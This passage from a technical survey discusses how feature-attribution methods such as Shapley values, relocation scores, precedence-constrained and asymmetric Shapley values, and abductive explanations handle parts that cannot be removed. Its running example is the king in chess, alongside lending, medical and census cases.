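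The scores also depend on how many versions of a fact the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features $A$ and $B$, then add $C$, an exact copy of $B$. Suppose the model outputs the product of $A$ and $B$, which are independent and each equal 1 in half of the cases. When both are 1, each has a conditional Shapley value of 0.375. After $C$ is added, the paper's formulas give 0.417 to $A$ and 0.167 each to $B$ and $C$. $A$'s score rises, and $B$ and $C$ together score less than $B$ did alone, although the model's output is unchanged in every possible case.

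### Learned masks for chess positions

*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* describes a way to learn which pieces a neural network can do without. Hammersborg and Strümke trained two networks together. The first, the masker, takes the whole position and assigns each piece a probability of staying visible. The second receives only the visible pieces and learns to reproduce the move probabilities of a strong chess network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. A penalty pushes the masker to hide as much as possible, so a piece with a high probability of staying visible is apparently one that the second network needs.

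Hiding a king this way keeps the input within the second network's training distribution, because that network has trained on partly hidden positions. It can learn that an apparently empty square may contain a hidden piece.

In one puzzle, the solution is to checkmate the black king in one move, yet the king had low importance. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the second network could predict the king's location because a king and rook are often arranged that way in that corner. When they moved the king to a more unusual square, its importance rose considerably.

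We would expect this if the masker hides whatever the network can infer. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a single pair of positions and moving the king also changes the tactical situation. Another limitation is that the masks describe the second network, which may work differently from the one it imitates. In another puzzle, the masker gave very low importance to the bishop that makes the winning move, and the network apparently failed to find that move.

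Hammersborg and Strümke warn that the penalty may lead the networks to obscure information instead of removing it. They can guarantee that the second network never receives a hidden piece as input, but not that it learns nothing about the piece. The masker gets the whole board as input, so its choice of what to show can encode information about hidden pieces. For instance, it might show a harmless pawn on a2 only when the black king is on g8, and the second network could learn to infer the king's location from the pawn. The map would then highlight the pawn and not the king, even though the second network was using the king's location.

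### Marginal or conditional

The dispute over these two kinds of removal began with SHAP. Its inventors, Lundberg and Lee, defined it with conditional averages in 2017. These are hard to compute, so their general-purpose program used marginal draws as an approximation, which is exact if the features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland tried to improve the approximation for features that depend on each other. According to Chen and colleagues, these three researchers drew the absent features from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution fitted to the data, from a more flexible distribution related to it, or from the data directly. Janzing and colleagues describe the last method as giving more weight to cases that more closely match the features still present.

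Janzing and colleagues consider such improvements a mistake, because in their view the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish the real features of a person from the numbers that somebody enters into a program. A bank clerk can type in a different income without changing the applicant's age or job, and the program responds only to what the clerk typed. To find out what an input does, we should therefore set it by hand and leave the others as they usually are. Causal inference writes this as $do(\cdot)$, and here it gives exactly the marginal value function:

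$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

They also tested the two approaches on linear models and found smaller errors with marginal draws. But they measured the errors against $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so they assumed the point in dispute. Their causal argument is much stronger than this experiment.

Rozenfeld adds that, with two features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of two sets of scores, one that assumes the first feature causes the second and one that assumes the reverse. If the features are age and having a driving licence, the idea that getting a licence makes people older gets as much weight as the idea that age leads to getting a licence. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats correlation as causation. On this view, impossible inputs are a practical problem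 that better data or better models can often reduce. That may be true for many models, but more data would not help in chess, because every game has both kings.

Frye and colleagues start from what the model does with real cases. If two models give the same output for every case that can occur, conditional removal gives them the same scores, while marginal removal may not. They also point out that if a model has learned the true probability of each outcome $y$, conditional removal gives the true probability for anybody who knows only some of the features:

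$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

Covert and colleagues argue that conditional removal is the only kind consistent with the usual rules of probability. As a check, Frye and colleagues used answers to ten yes-or-no questions about drug use to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of questions and used the models' accuracy as the value function. These Shapley values agreed with the scores from conditional removal on a single model trained on all ten questions.

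Rozenfeld's objection matters less for scores that measure information in this way, because they aren't meant to describe what would happen if somebody changed an input. They would mislead a rejected applicant who read them as advice.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They acknowledge that this is expected from the formula for linear models, but it is still a fair illustration, because an applicant gains nothing from changing a feature that the bank's model doesn't use.

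In their second example, Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted Lasso, a type of linear model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Marginal scores give the ignored genes no credit. Conditional scores share the credit within each group, and they recovered more of the 40 genes. Marginal scores also did better when Lasso was replaced with a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. A researcher who wants to learn about the disease can therefore use conditional scores or change the model.

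Kumar and colleagues are less optimistic and call the choice a catch-22. Marginal scores depend on how the model behaves in situations it wasn't built for. Conditional scores require a second model of how the features are related, and an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for each of the $2^d$ coalitions. An error in this second model can then be mistaken for a property of the original model.

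The choice between conditional and marginal removal makes no difference for a part that never varies, since the proof above applies to both. It matters for constraining parts that do vary. If the rest of the position reveals where a guard is, conditional removal will tend to undervalue the guard. Marginal removal won't undervalue it for that reason, but its score may be based partly on illegal boards.

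### The debate in 2026

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Marginal and conditional removal give the same value function only if the features are independent. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They recommend that researchers publish the value function and the reference along with the scores. This would at least let a reader check whether a feature with a score of zero ever varied.

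Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including fixed baselines and marginal, conditional and uniform draws. Some others used reference cases with a particular outcome, which would let a bank compare a rejected applicant only with accepted ones. No version was best on all the numerical tests. Results differed even between two fixed baselines, with zero doing best on some tests and the average doing poorly on several.

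Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews, some with explanations and some without. None of the eight versions made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. The study left out methods that need a generative model to produce realistic stand-ins, because these are hard to run fast enough for fraud detection. So the results don't settle whether more elaborate forms of conditional removal, such as the one Frye and colleagues propose, would help people more.

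## Moving a part instead of removing it

Every legal chess position has two kings, but each can stand on many squares. An analyst can find out how much a king's square matters by moving the king to others. This is relocation, a counterfactual that keeps a part but changes its place or state. A chess engine can evaluate every board in the comparison, so the analyst doesn't have to invent a value for a board without a king.

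### A score for the king's square

Let $f(x)$ be White's chance of winning in the actual position $x$, and let $x^s$ be the same position with White's king on square $s$. The analyst chooses which other legal squares to try and gives each a weight $\pi(s)$, so that the weights add up to 1. The relocation score is the actual value minus the weighted average of the others:

$$R_K = f(x) - \sum_s \pi(s)\, f(x^s)$$

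Suppose, using made-up numbers, that White's chance of winning is 0.9 with the king on its actual square, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 with the king on four other squares. Weighted equally, those four average 0.6, so the king's score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which means White is better off with the king where it is.

The general idea behind the relocation score is older. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) describes a removal method that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008. They suggested three ways to get a prediction without a feature: label the feature as unknown, retrain the model without it, or average over its possible values. The relocation score uses the third. It treats the king's square as the feature and averages over only the legal squares, so every board in the average has exactly one white king.

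Positive and negative differences can cancel. If White's chance is 0.5 now, and would be 0.1 on half of the other squares and 0.9 on the rest, the score is zero even though the king's square matters a great deal. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, a chapter on explaining individual predictions, avoids this by averaging the absolute differences:

$$A_K = \sum_s \pi(s)\, \bigl|f(x) - f(x^s)\bigr|$$

In this case $A_K$ is 0.4. It measures how much depends on the king's square, while $R_K$ measures whether that square is a good one. A player would usually want to know both.

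### Which squares to compare

The weights can change the score considerably. In the example, suppose the squares worth 0.6 and 0.8 are one move away, and kings in real games stand on the square worth 0.8 far more often than on the others.

| Weights | Square worth 0.5 | Square worth 0.5 | Square worth 0.6 | Square worth 0.8 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
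| One move away | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Frequency in games | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Uniform weights count every square on the board equally, including those where no sensible player would put a king in the middle of a game. Many of these squares would be disastrous, so an ordinary castled king tends to score high just for not being on one of them. Comparing the king's square only with squares one move away is closer to the player's actual decision. This is also quick to calculate because there are at most eight such squares, but it can't show that the king is on the wrong side of the board.

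Frequencies from real games show how the king's position compares with where kings usually stand. The analyst has to count only positions from the same phase of the game, because kings usually shelter behind pawns in the middlegame and move towards the centre in the endgame. Mixing the two phases would make a well-placed endgame king look unusual.

With frequencies, it also matters whether the average includes the actual square. If that square has weight $\pi_0$, its own term cancels part of $f(x)$, and the score becomes

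$$(1 - \pi_0)\,\bigl[f(x) - \bar f\,\bigr]$$

where $\bar f$ is the average over the other squares, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. If seven kings in ten stand on the actual square, the score shrinks to 30% of what it would otherwise be. At $\pi_0 = 1$ it is zero, as for any part that never varies. The learned masks of Hammersborg and Strümke, which gave a king on a usual square little importance, may reflect a similar effect. Leaving the actual square out of the average avoids the problem.

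The chapter on oscillations has an example of both effects. Its model estimates that Henry, a 47-year-old man travelling first class on the *Titanic*, had a 24.6% chance of surviving. When every observed value gets equal weight, the number of siblings and spouses aboard scores 0.169, just ahead of age at 0.167. When values are weighted by how common they were among the passengers, the number of siblings and spouses becomes less important relative to the other features, because most passengers had none aboard and high numbers were rare. With equal weights, gender has the highest score, 0.337, but this is an average over both genders, and Henry's actual gender contributes a difference of zero. Changing him to a woman must therefore move the prediction by twice as much, from about 25% to 92%.

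### The free turn

An engine's search already includes the king's moves. If White's best move is to put the king on g1, the evaluation of the actual position equals the evaluation after that move, with Black to play. If the analyst relocates the king to g1 but leaves the turn with White, White has in effect made the best move and can move again.

The following numbers are invented, but they fit a position like the one in Khismatullin–Eljanov, where a step from f1 to g1 was best:

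| White's chance of winning | White to move | Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| King on f1 (actual square) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| King on g1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With White to move on both boards, the score for this pair of squares is $0.7 - 0.8 = -0.1$. White can reach g1 anyway, so the loss of 0.1 is the value of the extra turn.

Passing the turn to Black after relocating the king removes this advantage. The altered board is then the position after the king move, and the score is $0.7 - 0.7 = 0$. But no legal king move can lead to a better evaluation than the best move, so, apart from search errors, the score for squares one move away can never be negative. A king that stands on a terrible square but can step to safety would score zero or more. The score compares an average king move with the best move, which is useful when choosing a move but doesn't measure how well the king is placed.

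To judge the square itself, the analyst could give Black the turn on both boards. The score is then $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, which correctly shows that the king would be much better on g1 if White had no time to move it. When the best move is a king move, this difference is $-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the size of the threat. This comparison isn't available when White is in check, because White can't pass then.

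The turn also determines which squares are legal. In Spinnato's example with two white rooks against a queen, White's king stands on f3. It could stand on 52 other squares if it is White's turn, but only 37 if it is Black's, because Black's queen attacks the other 15. These illegal squares are often the most dangerous ones, so leaving them out can make a safe king look less valuable. Spinnato switches the turn only on boards that are otherwise illegal. For relocation, this would mix boards with and without a free turn in the same average, so it is better to fix the turn and leave out the illegal squares.

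Passing makes up for only one move. A king needs four moves to get from e1 to e5, so relocating it there still saves three. For distant squares, the score can therefore show that the king would be better elsewhere without showing that it could get there in time. Relocating the king from e1 may also remove the right to castle, in which case the boards differ in more than the king's square.

### The king's square in a Shapley calculation

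Relocation changes one thing at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it can miss a king that shares a guard duty with another piece. A Shapley calculation can include the king's square as a player beside the other pieces. For the other pieces, "absent" means that they are off the board. For the king's square, it means that the king stands on a square drawn from $\pi$:

$$v(S \cup \{K\}) = w(S), \qquad v(S) = \sum_s \pi(s)\, w^s(S)$$

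Here $w(S)$ is the evaluation with the pieces in $S$ and the king on its actual square, and $w^s(S)$ is the evaluation with the same pieces and the king on $s$. Every board has both kings, so the constant $c$ from the earlier calculation disappears. The empty coalition is still worth 0.5, and the scores add up to the same total as Spinnato's.

In the earlier example, a rook added 0.3 to White's chances when the king was safe but only 0.1 when the king was exposed and the rook had to protect it. A pawn added 0.1 in either case. Suppose the king is on a safe square and all the alternatives are exposed. The square adds nothing without the rook and 0.2 with it. The rook comes before the king's square in half the orders, so the square scores 0.1. The rook adds 0.1 when it comes before the square and 0.3 when it comes after, so it scores 0.2.

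In the second row below, the king is exposed and the alternatives are safe. In the third row, the king is safe, but White has a weaker piece that adds 0.1 wherever the king stands.

| Position | King's square | Rook or weaker piece | Pawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe king, rook | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Exposed king, rook | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Safe king, weaker piece | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

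The last two positions have the same evaluation, and the king got the same score in both when the calculation removed it. The new calculation gives it a different score in each, because it includes boards with the king on other squares. A negative score now means the king is badly placed. A shortage of material now affects the king's score only if it changes how much the king's square matters.

Trying ten alternative squares for the king in every coalition would take eleven times as many evaluations, increasing Spinnato's running time for 14 pieces from five minutes to nearly an hour. Choosing one square at random for each coalition would be much faster, though less precise. The analyst should choose only from squares that are empty on the full board, since otherwise removing a piece would also give the king a new square.

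### Attempts to move pieces

A University of Debrecen thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, applies this idea to the choice of a move. It adapts LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, whose coefficients serve as scores. LIME normally needs only a record of whether each part is intact in each copy, so a king on another square can count as altered, just as a missing rook does. The thesis calls moving a piece in this way translation and gives the king as the main reason for it.

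The adapted method performed on par with the state of the art on 102 chess puzzles, which suggests that adding translation doesn't make the scores worse in general. The result is weaker evidence that the kings' scores are right, because each puzzle has only two kings and a method could score them badly but still do well overall.

SARFA's formula would also work with relocated kings, but Puri and colleagues limit it to moves that are legal in both positions. A king relocated from f1 can't move from f1 to g1, so the method could show how the king's square affects a queen move but not explain the king's own move.

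Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, used relocation to test language models that choose a chess move and explain it. The main experiments use endgame puzzles. In 25 puzzles, Parfenova shifted a king or a pawn, keeping the position legal, to see whether a model responds to the new board or repeats a generic explanation. The model's move changed in 96% of the altered puzzles, and the highest-probability move changed in all of them. The explanations changed too, with an average text similarity of only 0.203, although some stock phrases remained.

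The models are sensitive to the position of a king or pawn, but that doesn't show that they understand why the position matters. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the stronger models in the study, suggested a legal move in only 51% of cases and the correct one in 8%. A model that plays this erratically might change its move after almost any edit. To use such a test for attribution, a researcher would need to know how often the model changes its move when an irrelevant piece is shifted instead.

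A small edit can also change too much, which is why Hammersborg and Strümke rejected altered boards. The chess networks they studied take the current position and the seven before it as input. If an analyst relocates the king only on the current board, the king will seem to have jumped across the board in one move. Relocating it in all eight positions may avoid the jump but could make some of the earlier ones illegal. An engine that uses only the current board doesn't have this problem.

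### A king that can be captured

Relocation measures the importance of where the king stands, but not the importance of having a king. For a piece that can leave the board, the two are parts of the leave-one-out score. If $x^s$ now stands for the position with piece $i$ on square $s$, then

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = R_i + \Bigl[\sum_s \pi(s)\, f(x^s) - f(x \text{ without } i)\Bigr]$$

The bracket is the value of having the piece on a typical square. Older chess programs made a similar distinction. According to *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a neural-network chess engine, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation at the time gave each piece a score for its existence and a separate bonus or penalty for its square. Suppose a rook's existence were worth 5 pawns, its current square 0.2, and the other squares 0 on average. Its leave-one-out score would be 5.2, but its relocation score would be only 0.2. Calculating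 the bracket for a king again requires a board without one.

An analyst can study the rest of the king's role by replacing it with a piece that moves in the same way but has no special status. Players of chess variants call this piece a Mann. It moves one square in any direction, and the opponent can capture it like a knight or a rook. With $x^M$ for the position in which White has a Mann instead of a king, the king's importance splits into two differences:

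$$\underbrace{f(x) - f(x^M)}_{\text{special status}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{f(x^M) - f(x \text{ without the Mann})}_{\text{movement and presence}}$$

The analyst still has to invent a rule for how a side without a king can lose. The simplest rule is that it can't lose, so White can only win or draw. An engine could then search the game under this rule, and the analyst wouldn't have to assign a value to any board directly.

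With a white king and rook against a bare black king, White's chance of winning is about 98%. Replacing White's king with a Mann doesn't change this. The Mann attacks the squares next to it, so the black king still can't step there, and White can still force mate. The king's special status is therefore worth zero. Without the Mann, the rook can't force mate and the game is a draw, so the Mann's movement and presence are worth 0.48. This agrees with the result of forbidding the king to guard squares.

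The special status matters when White's king is in danger. If Black is about to give mate, replacing the king with a Mann limits White's loss to a piece at most and might raise White's chances from 0 to 0.6, so the special status would score −0.6. With best play, its score can never be positive under this rule, because White could always treat the Mann as a king and avoid leaving it under attack. This difference measures only how the king constrains its own side, through checks, pins and the danger of mate.

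The result depends on the invented rule. If White lost once Black had captured all of White's pieces, the scores could be different. Stockfish is another problem because its network looks up the other pieces by the king's square. A programmer could use the Mann's square instead, but the network would still evaluate the Mann as a king. Training a new network on games with a Mann would fix this, but any differences between the two networks would then affect the scores.

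### Age in a heart-risk calculator

Some models outside chess have an input that the user can't leave out. The online calculator QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Users can leave the cholesterol, blood pressure and body mass index fields blank, but they must enter an age between 25 and 84.

Entering an age of zero to represent "no age" would be like evaluating a board without a king. Relocation uses the 59 other permitted ages instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman of 70 has a risk of 20%, and that with her other answers unchanged her risk would be 2% at age 40, 5% at 50, 11% at 60 and 30% at 80. With equal weights, the average of those four risks is 12%, so her age scores 8 percentage points, the difference between 20% and 12%. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, to represent a younger population, the average would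 be 7.5% and the score 12.5 points.

Ages only one year from hers would be a poor choice here. If the risk were 19% at 69 and 21% at 71, the average would be 20% and her age would score zero, or only 1 point on the absolute version of the score, although it may be the main reason for her high risk. A single king move can decide a chess game, but the risk in this example changes gradually with age, so the comparison has to cover a wider range of ages.

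The calculator also gives a relative risk, which holds age fixed much as Spinnato holds the kings fixed. According to Lab Tests Online UK, this is the person's risk divided by that of healthy people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. If healthy women of 70 had a risk of 16%, her relative risk would be 1.25. This can help a patient see how much of the risk might be avoidable, but it can't show how much comes from age.

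Like marginal removal, permitted ages can still produce unlikely combinations, such as a 25-year-old with several illnesses that are common at 70.

Unlike with the king, researchers can also measure how much it helps to have age as an input at all. They could train a second model without age, as in Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's second suggestion, and compare its predictions with the original's. People whose age is unknown still have heart attacks, so researchers could check both models against what happened to real patients.

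## Testing only combinations that the rules allow

Relocation avoids kingless boards by keeping the king on the board. Another method still adds and removes parts but skips the combinations that the rules forbid. The analyst then has to invent values for almost none of the impossible boards, but the rules now affect which part gets the credit for what several parts achieve together.

### Putting the king on the board first

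In 1992 Faigle and Kern published a version of the Shapley value for games in which some players can arrive only after others. Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2015), in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*, set out the method. It discards every order of arrival that breaks the rules and averages a player's added value over the orders that remain. With $\Pi$ for the set of permitted orders and $P_\pi(i)$ for the players that arrive before $i$ in order $\pi$, the score is

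$$H_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\bigl[v(P_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\pi(i))\bigr]$$

For chess, the obvious rule is that White's king arrives before White's and Black's other pieces (Black's king is on the board throughout, as before). In every permitted order, the king then joins an otherwise empty board worth $c$ and turns it into a board with two bare kings, worth $b$. Every other piece arrives when both kings are already there, so its score is the same as its Shapley value with the kings fixed. If each piece always adds the same amount $a_i$,

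$$H_K = b - c, \qquad H_i = a_i$$

In the earlier example, the rook adds 0.3, the pawn adds 0.1 and the bare kings are worth 0.5. Only two of the six possible orders start with the king.

| | King | Rook | Pawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King fixed | no score | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| King arrives at any time, $c = 0$ | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| King arrives first, $c = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
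| King arrives first, $c = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The rook and the pawn regain the half of their score that they lost when the king was a veto player. The analyst also needs a value for only one kingless board, instead of four, or instead of 16,384 if there are 14 other pieces.

The value of $c$ still decides where the king ranks. The king outranks the rook if $c$ is below 0.2 and falls behind the pawn if $c$ is above 0.4. The calculation adds the term for the king that Spinnato's method leaves out, but that term is a constant, so the king gets $0.5 - c$ whether it is safe behind its pawns or about to be mated.

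### Credit for a joint result

The king scores low because of how the method divides joint results. The ordinary Shapley value splits a group's joint contribution equally among its members. Faigle and Kern replace the symmetry axiom with one based on "hierarchical strength", the proportion of permitted orders in which a player is the last of its group to arrive. They divide the joint contribution in proportion to this strength. Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019) justify this in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* on the grounds that only the last player to arrive determines whether the group forms.

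A king that always arrives first never joins a group that already contains another piece, so it gets no credit for what they do together. In a two-player example from Algaba and colleagues, both players are needed to earn 1 and one of them has to arrive first. That player scores 0 and the other scores 1. They compare this to a company whose workers make a product that earns nothing until the managers sell it. In the same way, a rook gets all the credit for a checkmate, as it did when the kings were fixed.

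*The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) compares Faigle and Kern's method with one in which players need permission from their superiors before they can contribute. A coalition is then worth only as much as the largest part of it that has permission. If every piece needs the king's permission, any coalition without the king is worth the same as the empty one, which gives the veto-player scores again. Both methods allow only the empty combination and those that include the king. But the permission method assigns a value to the forbidden combinations, while Faigle and Kern's method discards the orders that pass through them. With $c = 0$, the same rule of chess can therefore give the king 0.70 or 0.50, depending on the method.

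An analyst can turn other rules into orders of arrival too. In Spinnato's example with a white pawn on f4 and a white rook behind it on f3, removing the pawn leaves the black king in check from the rook on White's turn, which is illegal, so the pawn has to arrive before the rook. Suppose the pawn adds 0.1 on its own and the rook then adds another 0.1, while a repair such as Spinnato's values the rook without the pawn at 0.4. The ordinary Shapley values are −0.05 for the pawn and 0.25 for the rook. If the pawn must arrive first, each piece scores 0.1. These scores don't depend on any illegal board, but the pawn's score no longer shows that the pawn blocks the rook, because it is never added to a board that already has the rook.

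If either of two pieces could block the rook, the rule becomes that at least one of them must come before the rook. Faigle and Kern's model can't express this, because it requires each player to have a fixed list of players that must come before it. Algaba and colleagues mention extensions that derive the permitted orders from more general collections of coalitions.

They also found that a player who contributes nothing can change the other players' scores. Suppose players 1 and 2 are both necessary to earn 1, so each scores $\tfrac12$. Now add an idle player 3 who can arrive only after player 1. Three orders are allowed, and player 1 arrives after player 2 in only one of them, so player 1 now scores $\tfrac13$ and player 2 scores $\tfrac23$. Adding many more idle players who must arrive after player 1 would push player 1's score towards zero. To prevent this, Algaba and colleagues calculate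 hierarchical strength within each group, ignoring everybody outside it.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, apply restricted orders to machine learning. They give each order a weight $w(\pi)$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\pi(i))\bigr]$$

A weight of zero excludes an order, and equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. The scores satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom for any weights. They do not always satisfy symmetry, so two features that add the same amount to every coalition can get different scores.

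Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage when one feature causes another. In the earlier model with two identical inputs, each scored 0.25 with conditional removal. If the first input causes the second, an analyst may want to give the first all the credit. Putting the cause first in the order gives it a score of 0.5 and the other input 0. The analyst doesn't need to know every causal relationship. If the analyst knows only that one feature comes before the rest, that feature goes first and the others can follow in any order, as with the king.

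One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a network that predicts high incomes from census data. Age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the highest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and because it comes before them, it gets the credit for the information they share.

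So going first helped sex, although it costs the king its share of every joint result. The examples with two guards and two attackers show why:

| | Arrives first | Arrives second |
|---|---|---|
| Two guards, either suffices | 1 | 0 |
| Two attackers, both needed | 0 | 1 |

A part added first gets more credit if later parts duplicate what it does, and less if it does little without them.

This is the main objection in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023). In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is the product of two independent features, each following a bell curve centred on zero. Knowing only one feature doesn't change the expected product, so the feature that comes second gets all the credit, although the two have identical roles. When the outcome is $(2X_1 + 2X_2)^2$, the second feature gets three times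 as much credit as the first.

This matters to engineers who put causes first to find the root of a problem. In a mobile network, a base station's settings affect load and interference, which affect radio channel quality and finally the user's experience. If bad settings do harm only when the load is heavy, most of the harm may be attributed to the load.

Kelen and colleagues recommend using asymmetric values with generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature and so limit such interactions. These models are less flexible and may predict less accurately. Shannon's material count is an additive model, so the order in which pieces arrive doesn't affect its scores.

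Another objection is that adding a very weak causal link can change the scores sharply. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) gives an example in which two features each score about −0.25. If the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the scores change to about 0 and −0.5. This is a serious problem when the analyst is guessing at the causes. It is less serious for the king, because the laws of chess clearly require it to be on the board.

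The scores can also depend on whether a model predicts from causes or from effects. Suppose smoking leads to lung damage, which leads to an illness. Smoking comes first, so it gets credit for everything it reveals about the illness. Now suppose an illness leads to inflammation, which leads to a fever. Inflammation comes first, so the fever scores zero if it adds no further information. *cc-Shapley* (2026) criticises this as inconsistent, because an intermediate step doesn't change the score of a distant cause but can reduce the score of a distant effect to zero.

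Excluding orders sometimes saves a lot of computation. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) study data in which one feature influences all the others, and the others have no further links among themselves. Calculating exact Shapley values for such data is intractable even for some models that use a single feature. Requiring the influencing feature to come first makes the scores efficient to calculate for models such as decision trees. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) works through a three-feature example with the same structure as the king, rook and pawn. Feature G has to come first, so D can join only G alone or G and C together. The package described in *shapr* (2025) lets users specify a partial order and leave features in the same group unordered.

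### Explanations that guarantee a decision

Logic-based methods start from a different question: which feature values are enough to guarantee the model's decision, whatever the other features are? An abductive explanation is a set of such values from which nothing can be dropped without losing the guarantee. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, the features in $S$ guarantee the decision if

$$f(y) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } y \text{ with } y_S = x_S$$

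*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. If an applicant meets all these conditions, the approval has three abductive explanations: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

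Known rules can shorten an explanation. Suppose a model predicts a high income only for people who are married, have "husband" as their relationship, and work in sales. Without any rules, the explanation for such a person needs all three features, because the method also tests unmarried husbands. If the analyst adds the rule that every husband is married, the explanation needs only "husband" and "sales", even though the model still uses marital status.

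The rule about husbands comes from Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Their program searches a dataset for if–then rules without exceptions, uses them to shorten explanations, and reports which rules it used so people can check them. They build on Gorji and Rubin, who argued that background knowledge helps by ruling out impossible combinations.

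Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, prove that every explanation found without constraints contains one that is valid under the constraints. A constraint only removes inputs from the test, so a set of features that passed without it still passes, and the analyst may be able to drop some of those features.

The presence of White's king is an extreme case because the rules alone imply it. It therefore drops out of every explanation, so taking the rules into account reduces the credit the king gets.

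The same can happen to the bank's age check. A program that learns rules from the bank's data would learn that every applicant is an adult and drop age from every explanation. The explanations are supposed to be guarantees, but they would then fail for a 17-year-old. A rule that holds throughout a dataset may not hold outside it, so it helps that Yu and colleagues report which rules they relied on.

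Background knowledge also changes contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose values would have to change for the decision to change. In the example with the husband, changing marital status alone would be enough if the method allowed unmarried husbands. The rule that husbands are married makes that change invalid, just as the rules of chess make it invalid to remove only the king from a position.

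Constraints can create new explanations as well as shorten old ones. Cooper and Amgoud describe a model that outputs the value of one feature and ignores the rest. In their data, this feature is 1 exactly when the number of other features equal to 1 is at least half the total number of features, rounded down. With eleven features, that threshold is five, so if all eleven equal 1, any five of the ten ignored features guarantee the output. This gives 252 explanations that don't include the feature the model uses, and one that does.

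Similarly, if a decision in chess depends only on whether White's king is on g1, then "the king is on g1" explains it. But so does a complete description of the other 63 squares, which reveals where the king is. Cooper and Amgoud would discard the long explanation because it applies to only one board, while the short one applies to every board with the king on g1. In general, they reject an explanation if another covers all the same permitted cases and more. Explanations that meet this standard are much harder to compute. Checking only a sample of cases makes the task easier, but the resulting explanations may not be consistent with one another.

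### Relevant features that score zero

Abductive explanations provide a way to test Shapley scores. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it appears in none of the decision's abductive explanations. According to Biradar and colleagues, Huang and Marques-Silva observed that SHAP often gives positive scores to irrelevant features. They also criticize the reverse case, in which a relevant feature scores zero.

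A small invented example has both faults. A shop charges members €1 for delivery, whatever they order. Non-members pay nothing for a large order and €4 for a small one. Each of the four combinations is equally common. For a member with a large order, membership alone guarantees the charge of €1, so the size of the order is irrelevant. The average charges are:

| What is known | Average charge |
|---|---|
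| Nothing | €1.50 |
| Member | €1.00 |
| Large order | €0.50 |
| Both | €1.00 |

Membership lowers the average by 0.50 if it comes first and raises it by 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0, even though it is the relevant feature. The size of the order is irrelevant, but it lowers the average by 1 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore −0.50, which is the entire change divided between the two features.

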